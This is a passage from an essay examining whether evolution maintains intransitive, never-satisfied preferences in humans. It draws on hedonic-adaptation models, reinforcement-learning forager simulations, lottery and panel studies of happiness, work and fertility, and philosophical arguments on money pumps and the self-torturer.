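Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare the problem to using an old voltmeter. If you set the range too high, the needle barely moves, and if you set it too low, the needle sticks at the top. In their model, a person sees only which of several bands an outcome falls in, and has to guess between two outcomes in the same band. With a single boundary, let ξ be the share of outcomes below it. The chance of choosing the worse of two outcomes is

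½ξ² + ½(1 − ξ)²

The chance of error is lowest when ξ is one half, so the boundary should be at the median. The person will then be wrong a quarter of the time. With N boundaries, each band should contain the same share of outcomes, and the chance of error is 1/(2(N + 1)). Nine boundaries reduce it to 5%.

Whenever an outcome falls in a band, that band's boundaries move slightly closer together. Bands therefore become narrow where outcomes are common, and they shift when conditions change. The person doesn't need to know any statistics for this to work.

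Robson and Robalino simulated a treadmill with nine boundaries and outcomes between 0 and 1. For the first 20,000 rounds, all outcomes were equally likely. High outcomes then became much more common, which raised the average outcome from 0.50 to 0.83. Measured by the number of boundaries an outcome exceeds, average utility was 4.5 before the change, 7.8 just after it, and 4.5 again once the boundaries had adjusted. An outcome of 0.62 exceeded six boundaries at the start and none at the end.

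In the same model, average utility can stay above its old level in one case, when outcomes keep improving at a steady rate, because the boundaries always lag a little behind. This is probably the closest thing in the theory to a reward for continual striving. Maria, for example, might be lastingly happier with a herd that grows every year than with a large herd that stays the same size.

Robson and Robalino think there is compelling evidence that utility adapts, where "utility" means the brain activity that drives choice. In a 2014 experiment with two monkeys, for example, dopamine neurons fired in response to unexpected juice at rates close to the utilities that researchers had inferred from the monkeys' choices. Robson and Robalino are more tentative about whether reported happiness works in the same way.

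### Learners that are hard to please

Rayo and Becker's forager already knows what each route yields on average. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether dissatisfaction also helps a creature that has to find this out. They used reinforcement learning, in which a computer program, called an agent, learns from rewards by trial and error. Their agents searched a grid for food and learned from a "subjective" reward with up to three parts:

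w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

The actual reward, r, is 1 for food, −1 for poison and 0 elsewhere. Q is the value the agent has learned to expect from its move, so the second part represents habituation. ρ is a fixed aspiration, so the third part represents comparison with a desired level. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts. The researchers looked for the settings that worked best for each kind of agent and compared how much actual reward the agents collected.

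| Task on a 7 × 7 grid | Actual reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Reaching the food sends the agent to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| The food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps because it makes an agent explore. An agent that learns only from actual reward gives every empty square a value of 0, visited or not, and finds the food largely by wandering. An agent with an aspiration of 0.9 gives each empty square it visits a negative value, because the square falls short of that aspiration. Squares it hasn't tried still have a value of 0, so it goes to those next.

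Habituation is most useful when the food moves. An agent that feels the full reward at every visit comes to value the food square so highly that it stays there long after the food has gone, while one that has got used to the food values the square less and is soon driven away by sudden disappointment. When the food stayed put, habituation alone helped little or not at all. Most of the benefit came from the agent falling short of a standard, rather than from its pleasure fading.

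The design can also backfire. On a larger grid, some comparing agents learned to avoid food because reaching it returned them to the starting area, which they had learned to value negatively after many disappointing visits. One of them took three steps to reach food that was right next to it. Adding habituation prevented this, because an agent that expects the worst of a place is rewarded when nothing bad happens there. Aspirations can also be too low. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 finds empty squares rewarding and will probably never discover the food.

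In a second set of tasks, agents chose repeatedly between ten options with random payoffs. When all ten were about equally good, agents that made comparisons earned no more than the others, and their modeled happiness stayed low. When the payoffs kept drifting, agents whose aspirations rose at every step earned the most, about 7% more than agents that learned only from actual payoffs, but their modeled happiness kept falling.

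These simulations come closer than Rayo and Becker's model to showing that dissatisfaction keeps a creature searching. But the agents without it explored poorly and mostly tried new things at random. When the payoffs of the ten options were clearly different and didn't change, a standard algorithm that favours options it has seldom tried did better than every comparing agent. Curiosity might therefore produce some of the same searching without the misery. Dubey and colleagues also chose the agents' aspirations themselves, and they warn against generalising from simple grids to real life.

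### Wanting without liking

All of these models treat the signal that guides choice as if it were also the pleasure of getting the reward. The psychologist Kent Berridge has long argued that the two are separate in the brain. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he distinguishes "wanting", the pull of a reward, from "liking", the pleasure it gives. He uses quotation marks because both can occur without the person's awareness.

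In the 1980s, most researchers believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* recounts how taste experiments on rats changed Berridge's mind. In these experiments, researchers put a liquid directly into a rat's mouth and record its mouth and face movements. The rat doesn't have to look for the liquid or choose to drink it, so its reactions should show how much it likes the taste, regardless of its motivation.

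Damaging rats' dopamine pathways or blocking their dopamine receptors changes how much food they seek and eat, but may not change their reactions to tastes, according to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*. Raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet rewards and work harder for food, but *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that it does not reliably increase their signs of pleasure. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* describes how morphine injected into the nucleus accumbens, a part of the forebrain, does increase these signs. In one experiment that Berridge cites, cocaine addicts similarly worked for doses too weak to make them feel any pleasure or arousal.

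Not everyone accepts the separation. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that when researchers block certain dopamine receptors, rats lick sugar water in shorter bursts, as they do when the sugar is more dilute, which suggests that they enjoy it less. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Edmund Rolls proposes that genes specify a single goal, which produces both the effort to reach it and the emotion on getting it. He considers this more economical, but that is a weak argument, since evolution often produces clumsy designs.

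If Berridge is right, the brain could keep Maria buying cattle long after she stops enjoying them. However, the rat experiments used drugs and surgery to separate wanting from liking, so they don't show that ordinary success reduces liking while wanting stays the same.

Such a split would not make her preferences incoherent either, since people can consistently choose things that give them little pleasure. Addiction is a harder case, because Berridge says that "wanting" can diverge from what a person consciously desires. An addict may feel drawn to a drug that he would rather give up. That is a real conflict, but Maria does not have it, because she is drawn to cattle and also wants them on reflection.

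### Whether a treadmill is a cycle

Suppose Maria's happiness is 0.5 when her herd is the size she is used to. It rises by 0.05 for each animal above that size and falls by 0.05 for each animal below it, but can't go below 0 or above 1.

| Herd | Happiness when she is used to 10 | Happiness when she is used to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 |

Adaptation halves the happiness the herder gets from 20 cattle, but it never makes her prefer a smaller herd to a larger one. The same is true of any happiness signal that rises with herd size, wherever the reference point is. Her preferences are transitive at every moment, and she would not trade her herd for a smaller one before or after she adapts.

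Rayo and Becker leave out the effort of acquiring cattle, and including it changes the result slightly. Suppose that going from 20 cattle to 30 takes work that lowers her happiness by 0.2. While she is used to 10, she would rather stop at 20 and rest (happiness of 1) than work for 30 (0.8). But once she is used to 20, she would rather work for 30 (0.8) than rest (0.5), so she abandons her plan to stop at 20.

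Her preference reverses over time only because it is state-dependent. Her mistake is to forecast that 20 will be enough. People do make such mistakes. In a 1998 study that Robson and Robalino discuss, students in Michigan and Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with their lives, but the Michigan students expected people in Los Angeles to be much more satisfied. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that selection may even favour choosing by overly optimistic forecasts. If so, evolution has given people false beliefs about their future happiness, which is different from giving them circular preferences.

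In this theory, coarse perception makes people incoherent, not the treadmill. The forager whose happiness changes most between 45 and 55 kilos can't tell 51.2 kilos from 50.6, or 50.6 from 50, but she can tell 51.2 from 50. A trader could swap her down twice without her noticing, then charge her to swap back. This is a money pump that works through trades she regards as no loss. Adaptation limits the damage by concentrating the changes in her happiness within a narrow range. She can lose almost 2 kilos there in two unnoticed swaps, compared with almost 20 if the changes were spread evenly.

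The treadmill still resembles a money pump in that Maria, after working her way up to 40 cattle, is back at a happiness of 0.5, where she was with 10. If she was working for lasting satisfaction, years of effort have brought her none. Because each step brings her something she wanted, she may find this harder to notice than laboratory participants, who usually stop trading in a circle after a few rounds.

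But Maria, unlike the victim of a money pump, has 30 more animals than she started with and can feed a larger family. Whether she is worse off depends on why she wanted the animals. If she wanted to provide for her children, it matters little that the pleasure faded.

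## Surveys and natural experiments on income, work and children

Maria the cattle farmer and the foragers in the happiness models are hypothetical. If real people are like them, the satisfaction they get from a gain should soon fade, although they expected it to last, and the disappointment should lead them to work more and have more children. Economists and psychologists have tested parts of this prediction on lottery winners and on people who answer the same survey year after year. These studies are about satisfaction rather than cyclic preferences, so they bear mainly on the version of Gerard's argument in which people are never satisfied.

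### Money and lasting satisfaction

The belief that lottery winners end up no happier than anyone else goes back to a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas, whom they found through the phone book. The winners were not significantly happier than the others and did not expect to be in the future.

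Twenty-two winners are too few to show whether the money made them happier, less happy or neither. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, convert the difference between winners and controls to 0.014 standard deviations of happiness for every $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.025. The average prize was worth about $1.18 million. If happiness rises in proportion to the prize, the average winner gained about 0.17 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.41 to a gain of 0.74. Brickman and his co-authors also compared the groups only once, so they could not show that the winners' happiness had risen and then faded.

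Lindqvist and his co-authors had much better data. In 2016 Sweden's statistics office surveyed lottery players for them, 5 to 22 years after the draw, and received 3,362 responses. The economists compared only players who had the same chance of winning each prize, so luck alone decided who got more. They also published their analysis plan before seeing the answers, which kept them from picking the most striking results. An extra $100,000 after tax had the following effects.

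| Measure | Effect in standard deviations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with personal finances | 0.067 | 0.012 |
| Satisfaction with life overall | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | 0.016 |

People rated their happiness and their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and both averaged just over 7. $100,000 in prize money raised satisfaction by about 0.07 points and happiness by about 0.03, though chance could easily explain the increase in happiness. The effect on happiness was significantly smaller than the effect on satisfaction, but leaving out the largest prizes narrowed the gap. Money may improve people's opinion of their lives without much changing how they feel from day to day.

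The gain in life satisfaction showed no sign of fading. Among players who had won at least 11 years earlier, the effect of $100,000 was 0.058 standard deviations, larger than in the whole sample. Only the effect on satisfaction with finances was smaller for people who had won longer ago. However, the year people won was not random, so early and late winners may differ in other ways.

This is evidence against the view that people's standards always catch up with their wealth. But the survey began five years after the draw, so it could have missed an early burst of happiness that had already faded. Earlier studies covered the first two years, but they included so few large prizes that their results are almost useless for detecting such a burst. For example, a Dutch study estimated that happiness six months after a win changed by −0.112 standard deviations per $100,000, with a standard error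 of 0.216, which is not statistically significant.

### Work after a windfall

If lottery winners' wants grew to match their wealth, they might work as much as before. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players of working age and compared people whose prizes differed only by luck. A prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, lowered a winner's annual earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5% of the average. Earnings fell immediately and stayed lower for more than ten years, mostly because winners worked fewer hours. Winners were no more likely than others to change their employer or occupation.

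These figures imply average earnings of about 200,000 kronor a year, so a prize worth five years' pay led people to cut their earnings by only about a twentieth.

American lottery winners cut their earnings more than Swedish winners did. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, used tax records to compare people's earnings before and after they won a state lottery. For every $100 of extra wealth, households earned about $2.30 less a year. At that rate, $140,000 would lower a household's annual earnings by about $3,200, compared with about $1,900 in Sweden, including the smaller cuts made by winners' spouses. American households in the top quarter of incomes earned $3.10 less per $100, and those in the bottom quarter $1.30 less. High earners lose more pay for each hour they give up, so they may not have cut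 their hours by more.

Most winners keep working when they could afford to do much less. This can happen even if their wants don't grow with success. A person with stable preferences for both income and free time would use part of a windfall for each, and a prize of five years' pay is not enough to retire on at 35.

It is also unclear whether dissatisfaction keeps the winners at work, because Swedish winners were more satisfied with their lives than other players and still did most of the work they would have done without the prize. A defender of Gerard could point out that satisfaction rose and work fell, as he would predict. But a prize also makes pay less necessary, which would reduce work even if winners were no more satisfied than before. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need something that changes people's satisfaction without changing their finances.

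### Marriage, unemployment and disability

Panel surveys question the same people repeatedly, so researchers can compare their satisfaction before and after an event. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues used twenty rounds of a German panel to test whether people return to their earlier level of satisfaction. They could not rule out complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off, but they found little evidence that men adapt to unemployment.

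Failing to rule out complete adaptation doesn't show that adaptation is complete, because an imprecise estimate is also compatible with partial adaptation. Clark and colleagues described adaptation to marriage as incomplete in their 2006 draft of the same paper, so the answer for marriage seems to depend on details of the analysis.

The measured effect of an event can depend on the choice of baseline, because people's satisfaction often starts to change before the event. In an invented example, a couple's average satisfaction is 7.0 three years before their wedding, 7.4 the year before, 7.6 in the year they marry and 7.1 three years later. By then they are 0.3 points less satisfied than they were the year before the wedding, but 0.1 points more satisfied than they were three years before it.

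The evidence on disability is even less settled. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes the conclusion of Ed Diener and others that people adapted completely to marriage, but that after unemployment or severe disability they "did not fully adapt even after many years". Other researchers applied a different statistical model to one of the same surveys and found considerable adaptation to disability.

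Recent work supports the view that recovery depends largely on the event. *Navigating life's twists and turns*, from 2025, reports that the link between life events and well-being is weaker the longer ago the event happened. But it compares different people at one time instead of following each person, and people may be more likely to mention an old event if it still matters to them. *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics*, from 2026, reviews evidence that people tend to recover from events outside their control, whereas events partly caused by their own behaviour, such as divorce or losing a job, may lower their satisfaction more permanently. This conflicts with the German panel's results on divorce.

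Gerard's argument depends on successes ceasing to satisfy people, and marriage fits this fairly well. Unemployment may support it in another way, because a man who never gets used to being unemployed has a continuing reason to look for work. Misery that fades after a loss is harder to explain as a motive for effort.

But unhappiness does not seem to last longest where effort would help most. A severe disability can leave people less satisfied for years even when no effort will cure it. And if losing a job permanently lowers a man's satisfaction, he will remain less satisfied after he finds another, when unhappiness can no longer help him find work.

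### Wealth, parenthood and the number of children

Natural selection depends on how many children people have, not on how many hours they work. Evidence would support step 2 only if it showed that dissatisfaction leads people to have more children, either directly or by first making them richer.

There is some evidence that wealth leads people to have more children, at least for men. In *Fortunate Families?*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) found that for every million kronor won, men had 0.056 more children over the next ten years, an increase of 13.6%. The effect on women was small and not statistically significant. Among men who were unmarried when they won, the same amount raised the chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, or about 30%, mainly among those with below-average incomes. The economists estimate that the extra years of marriage account for roughly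 20–40% of the extra children.

The effect is real but small. If it grew in proportion to the prize, a man would need to win about 18 million kronor, or $2.5 million, to have one more child. In the United States, even this small effect is doubtful. *The Effect of Financial Resources on Homeownership, Marriage, and Fertility* used American tax data from 2000 to 2019 and found that winning the lottery made young adults have children slightly earlier but had little effect on the total number they had. However, when Cesarini and his co-authors combined their results with earlier lottery studies, they found that wealth increases fertility.

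Lottery winners don't work for their winnings, while a man who earns an extra million kronor may have less time for a family, so results from lotteries may not apply to earned income. Cesarini and his co-authors answer part of this objection by noting that most natural experiments on earned income find effects in the same direction as theirs when men and women are considered separately.

So the drive to earn more may lead a man to have slightly more children. This supports Gerard's argument, but it doesn't explain what makes the man work. In the lottery studies, the money came by luck, and on average the winners became more satisfied with their lives and had more children. If dissatisfaction made people have children, we might expect the more satisfied winners to have fewer, although the money also made children easier to afford and perhaps made the men more attractive as husbands.

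The joy of having a child seems to fade. Clark and colleagues could not rule out that German parents return to their earlier satisfaction, and the 2006 draft concluded that they adapt completely to a first birth. This may not hold everywhere, since *Evolution of Life Satisfaction Throughout the Gestation Process* (2025) reports that satisfaction around pregnancy and birth follows different patterns in different populations. It also reports that few studies have tracked it. The results may also depend on the question asked. A mother who sleeps four hours a night may feel miserable most days and still say she has never been more satisfied with her life as a whole.

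Even where parents' satisfaction returns to its old level, the effect on family size is unclear. On Gerard's account, parents whose delight has worn off should want another baby, as Maria wants more cattle. But it seems at least as likely that parents who found the first year exhausting will decide that one child is enough. Two people who adapt completely could therefore make opposite choices, and a graph of average satisfaction wouldn't show the difference.

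### Predicting one's own happiness

Gerard's mechanism works best if people do not foresee that their satisfaction will fade. The Michigan students' overestimate of how satisfied people were in Los Angeles doesn't show that people fail to foresee this, because the students were guessing about other people's lives and nobody tracked any student who moved.

In a proper test, researchers ask people before an event how happy they expect to be after it, then ask the same people afterwards how happy they are.

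Such a test can still go wrong if the two questions differ. Suppose a researcher asks Daniel how happy a promotion will make him, and he answers 9 out of 10. A year after the promotion, she asks how happy he is these days, and he says 7. He may have forecast badly, or he may have taken the first question to be about the promotion and the second to be about his whole life, including his bad back. If she had asked how he felt about the promotion, he might have said 9 again. To show that he forecast badly, she must ask about the same feeling both times and make it equally clear each time whether he should think about the promotion.

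Judging by the Swedish lottery results, someone who expects a prize to make her more satisfied with her life for many years will probably be right, but she will probably be wrong if she expects it to make her much happier. A researcher who treats "satisfaction" and "happiness" as synonyms could therefore count the same forecast as accurate or as an illusion.

People are right that money will help them, but they may well overestimate how much. An effect of 0.07 points on a ten-point scale for $100,000 is probably smaller than most would guess, and Lindqvist and colleagues mention that people may exaggerate the importance of money for well-being. If people learned the true size of the effect, they might work less without any change in what they value.

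### Measuring selection directly

All of this evidence is indirect. A direct test of step 2 would measure how inconsistently people choose, how many children they have, and how far those children inherit that inconsistency.

Let z be a person's inconsistency score, such as the percentage of triples in which their choices form a cycle. First take the average score of all parents, counting each parent once for every child, and subtract the average score of the whole population. The result is the selection differential, S. Then estimate the heritability, h², which is the share of the differences in z that comes from genetic effects parents can pass on. The standard formula for the change in the average score from one generation to the next, R, is

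R = h²S

Suppose half of a population scores 10% and has 2.0 children each, and the other half scores 20% and has 2.2 children each. (These numbers are invented.) The population's average score is 15%. Weighted by children, it is

(2.0 × 10 + 2.2 × 20) / 4.2 = 15.24

so S is 0.24 percentage points. With a heritability of 0.3, the average would rise by about 0.07 points in one generation. If the heritability were zero, it would not rise at all, however many children the inconsistent people had.

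A positive S could have several explanations. For example, people with less schooling might choose less consistently and also have larger families, which would make S positive even if inconsistency itself contributed nothing. Gerard claims that inconsistency makes people work more and that this work leads to more children, so a researcher would have to test both links. The researcher should also measure dissatisfaction separately, because it might predict hard work and large families even in people whose choices are perfectly consistent.

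A result of zero would not refute Gerard either, because he says that selection *maintains* incoherence, not that it is still increasing it. Perhaps an intermediate level is best, with very consistent people too easily contented and very inconsistent people unable to finish anything. If the population had already reached that level, S would be zero, but people at both extremes would have fewer children than people in the middle, so a test would have to look for that pattern.

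The lottery and panel studies measured money, satisfaction, work and births, but not the consistency of people's choices, so they can't be used to estimate S or h². The nearest substitute is to combine the Dutch experiment by Choi et al., in which more consistent people were wealthier, with the finding that wealth gave Swedish men slightly more children. In the Dutch experiment, one standard deviation more consistency went with about 17% more wealth (the middle of the range), which is about $25,000 for a household with $150,000. At the Swedish rate, that much extra wealth would give a man about 0.01 more children.

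This weakly suggests that selection favours consistency, if it favours anything. It is a very rough guess, because it combines a correlation in one country with a causal effect in another and leaves out every other way consistent people might differ as parents.

### Smaller families and the ancestral past

In most countries, people now have far fewer children than their great-grandparents did. This might count as evidence against Gerard's view, since people still work hard and want more than they have, but no longer turn their effort into large families.

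A few generations are too short for selection to have changed human wants much, as the 0.07 points in the example suggest. The change was mostly in people's circumstances, including contraception, the cost of raising a child and what else they could do with their time. For a hunter-gatherer, wanting more food, better shelter and higher standing in the group may have led fairly directly to more surviving children. The same wants may now lead to a larger flat and a master's degree instead. Falling fertility is therefore compatible with the idea that restlessness once raised fitness, but it isn't evidence for that idea.

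A Swedish man who wins a million kronor can choose when to have children and can expect almost all of them to survive, so we can learn little from him about a man whose children often died of hunger or disease. Neither the 0.056 additional children nor the lack of a clear effect among American winners shows whether wealth helped our ancestors reproduce. According to Cesarini and his co-authors, researchers who compare people with different incomes disagree, even about people today, on whether the richer ones have more children or fewer.

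Anthropologists could get closer to the original conditions by studying a foraging society without modern contraception. They could ask people how satisfied they are, record how long they work, and later count their surviving children. They would also need to know how well off each person was at the start. Otherwise, they could mistake the effects of food supply for the effects of satisfaction. A family that is always short of food might be dissatisfied, work long hours and have few children, while a hunter with rich hunting grounds might be satisfied and have eight, even if satisfaction had no effect on how many children they had.

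## Philosophical arguments on whether an evolved inconsistency is worth keeping

If anthropologists found that restless, inconsistent hunters raised more children than contented, consistent ones, this would support step 2 of Gerard's argument, but not step 3, which claims that what selection maintains in this way is part of human value.

### From evolved function to value

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), Stanovich argues that people should put their own goals first when these conflict with what would spread their genes. A man who learns that his craving for status helped his ancestors find wives has no new reason to indulge it.

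People don't try to maximise their fitness. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines a grandmother who does, and who would look after her grandchildren until she was too ill to be useful and then kill herself. Real grandmothers don't think like this, because selection had no way to give early animals the idea of fitness. It gave them rewards for things that usually led to offspring, such as eating fat and sugar, and people inherited those rewards. They eat an apple because it tastes good. So if people have circular preferences because these once raised fitness, it doesn't follow that they want fitness or want their preferences to be circular.

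However, natural selection also produced things that people would never give up. Yudkowsky accepts, without being troubled by it, that natural selection gave us both our love for our children and the tastes by which we judge natural selection. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit restlessness, it would also discredit a mother's love for her son.

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about moral beliefs. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, adapt an example by Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone once gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have grounds for it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection is like the pill because it shaped our values regardless of whether they were correct. Some philosophers use such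 arguments only against particular values, such as retribution, while others use them against morality as a whole. Some critics reply that the same reasoning would undermine too many of our other beliefs.

A preference isn't a belief, though, and a woman who likes sugar isn't mistaken just because evolution gave her the taste. The pill is a better comparison for the belief that restlessness is admirable, or an essential part of being human. People might have evolved to believe that whether or not it was true. This is a problem for Gerard's argument, because step 3 counts a trait's evolutionary origin in its favour. By the same reasoning, jealousy, vengefulness and hostility to strangers would be part of human value too, if they helped our ancestors reproduce. An evolutionary origin alone is therefore no reason to reject restlessness or to value it.

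We might still hesitate before removing something that evolution has kept. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggest asking of any proposed improvement to human beings why, if it is an improvement, we have not already evolved to be that way. They think a good answer will usually be one of three kinds, which can be applied here to a hypothetical drug that makes people's preferences consistent.

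Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, so when food was scarce, comparing options quickly and roughly may have been the best policy. Most people in rich countries can now spare the calories, and they face decisions their ancestors did not, such as which mortgage to choose.

We may also want something different from what selection favours. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that a mediocre technician who could never design a car might still convert a BMW into a crude device for collecting rain. Similarly, someone who cares more about a peaceful life than about having a sixth child can improve on what evolution produced, by her own standard, even if she could not have designed it. If circular preferences only lead her to work more and have more children, she has a reason to take the drug that removes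 them.

Finally, we may have tools that evolution lacked. Natural selection can't easily rebuild a brain full of makeshift solutions, but a person can write down three options and check whether her preferences among them are circular.

That evolution didn't make us consistent doesn't prove that consistency would be bad for us. But a drug that made our preferences consistent could still have side effects. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that drugs which keep people awake may do harm, because sleep has poorly understood functions besides saving energy. Similarly, discarding weaker evidence produces preference cycles in Tsetsos's model but also makes noisy decisions more accurate. A drug that stopped people from discarding it might make their preferences consistent but their judgement worse.

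### Whether a circle is a fault by the person's own standards

Most philosophers who think cyclic preferences are irrational argue, without appealing to evolution, that such preferences work against the person who has them. Their usual example is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) claims that in some possible situation, people with cyclic preferences would pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew every offer in advance, and that this reveals a fault in the preferences. He doesn't claim that they are likely to meet a dealer who would exploit them, or that they would lose much if they did.

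The condition about knowing every offer matters, because someone who foresees the offers can avoid the simplest money pump. Ana, as before, prefers the coast to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the coast. Suppose she has the coast ticket, and a dealer announces that he will offer her the city for the coast, then the mountains for the city, then the coast for the mountains and a dollar. He will leave as soon as she refuses an offer. Ana reasons backwards. If she ever has the mountain ticket, she will pay the dollar to get the coast. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with the coast and a dollar less, and she prefers the city to that. So she accepts the first offer, refuses the second and goes to the city without paying anything.

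*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a money pump that works even on someone who foresees it. Ana again has the coast ticket, and the dealer tells her his plan.

1. She can pay him a dollar to go away, and keep the coast ticket.
2. If she won't pay, he will offer her the mountains for the coast, and leave if she accepts.
3. If she refuses that too, he will offer her the city for the coast, and then leave whatever she does.

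Ana knows that she would accept the city if the dealer reached his last offer. When he offers the mountains, she would therefore be choosing between the mountains and the city, and she would take the mountains. So at the start she is choosing between the mountains and the coast with a dollar less. She prefers the coast even at that price, so she in effect pays the dealer to prevent her own later choices, although she could have kept the coast ticket for free by refusing every offer.

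Earlier pumps of this kind required Ana to keep trusting her own judgement after she had made an irrational choice. This one doesn't, because the trading ends when she accepts the first offer.

One can still question the argument's premises. It assumes that Ana is willing to give up a small amount of something she cares about, not necessarily money, to get what she prefers. It also assumes that her preferences stay the same throughout and that she judges each offer only by what she can still get, ignoring what she has already turned down.

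A sensible person might reject this last premise. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, thinks that anyone rational would refuse to trade once she realised what was going on. Ana could follow a rule never to end up with something plainly worse than what she could have kept, and so turn down all three offers. The rule would protect her, but it would also make her act against one of her preferences, because at the end she would have to keep the coast ticket when she could have the city, which she prefers.

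Gustafsson rejects the idea that sticking to a plan is a rational way out. To people who say that Ana could change her preferences, he replies that if she has to give up the circle to avoid the loss, the argument has succeeded. That reply seems right, but Ana could adopt a rule without giving up her preferences. Someone who prefers cake to fruit but eats fruit because he promised his doctor still prefers cake. Ana could likewise follow her circle on ordinary occasions and override it whenever she expects a dealer to exploit it. The money pump would then give her a reason to have the rule, but not to repair her preferences. People in trading experiments who stop losing money after a few rounds may have learned such a rule.

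Ana's preferences also leave it unclear whether losing the dollar made her worse off. She prefers the coast ticket with the dollar to the coast ticket without it. But she also prefers the city to the coast, the mountains to the city, and the coast with a dollar less to the mountains, so she might say that each of her three trades was an improvement. Calling the result a loss requires a reason for her to care more about the direct comparison than about the series of trades.

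This objection assumes that a series of improvements must end in something better, which is the principle Ana violates. Without that assumption, it doesn't follow that she is better off with a dollar less. She still has her direct preferences, and one of them is to keep the dollar, so losing it is a loss by her own standard.

It is harder to say how she should resolve the inconsistency. She could rank the coast first, or the mountains, or the city. If she judges each repair by the holiday it would give her, she will prefer ranking the coast first to ranking the mountains first, the mountains to the city, and the city to the coast. Her preferences among the repairs are therefore circular in the same way as her preferences among the holidays. She has a reason to want a consistent ranking, but that doesn't tell her which one to choose.

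Most people are in a better position, because only a few of their preferences form cycles. Someone with a cycle among three small lotteries can use his general views about money and risk to decide which choice was the mistake. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, many people revised such choices to fit rules they had endorsed.

### The self-torturer

Ana's circle has no obvious point, but some circles look reasonable at every step. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who wears a medical device that runs electric current through his body. The dial goes from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may either turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000 or leave it where it is. He can never turn it down, but each week he can try out the other settings, so he knows how the higher ones feel.

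Each step gives him $10,000 and adds no pain he can feel, so he prefers each setting to the one before it. But at setting 1,000 he would be in terrible pain for the rest of his life, and would gladly return all $10 million to go back to setting 0. His preferences therefore form a cycle of 1,001 settings.

Imagine a lawyer who each month considers staying at work a few minutes later for slightly more money. She never notices the extra minutes, so she always agrees, and after ten years she works until midnight and would return every pay rise to have her evenings back. This example is closer to what Gerard had in mind than the cycles in lottery experiments, because the circular preferences themselves keep her working. But they do so by leading her to an outcome she bitterly regrets, which is hardly a reason to value them.

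White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, divides the puzzle into two questions: if every step made sense, what was wrong with going all the way to 1,000, and if the next step always makes sense, how can it be rational to stop before then? Quinn answers that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance, say 300, and keep to it unless he learns something he did not anticipate. White objects that this identifies a mistake only in people who have made a plan. A man who never made one, and simply assumed that he would stop in time, could end up in agony at 1,000 without having broken any plan, yet he has clearly gone wrong somewhere.

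Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman compare the man's goal of a fairly painless life to the goal of writing a good book. No particular morning's work is necessary for the book, but a writer who takes every morning off will never finish it. She has acted irrationally over the year even if she did nothing irrational on any one day. White thinks this account is also incomplete, and proposes that we judge the man by the plans he could reasonably have made at the outset, whether or not he made any.

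These philosophers let the man keep his cyclic preferences but give him something, such as a plan or a long-term goal, to stop those preferences from ruining him. If they are right, cyclic preferences can be reasonable, but a person who has them needs to know when to stop acting on them.

Defenders of standard decision theory deny that every step is worth taking, and they have a good case. The man would pay more than $10 million to undo 1,000 steps. If the harms of the steps add up, the average step must therefore do him more harm than the $10,000 he gets for it can make up for. He can't feel this harm by comparing neighbouring settings, but he may be able to detect it by comparing both with a third. Settings 20 and 21 may feel the same, for example, even though only 21 feels different from 0. Gustafsson makes the same point about cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar, where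 only the first and last taste different from each other.

The blog post *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016) points out that money complicates the puzzle. A man's first $10,000 benefits him more than his thousandth, so the first few steps may be worth taking even though the average step is not. The post therefore replaces the payment with a short burst of intense pleasure. If each step brings the same pleasure and the same additional lasting pain, and these amounts add up, then either every step is worth taking or none is. On this view, the self-torturer is like the forager who could not tell 51.2 kilos of fruit from 50.6. He has good reason to rank the settings consistently, but he cannot perceive the ranking well enough to follow it.

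### Whether "better than" can run in a circle

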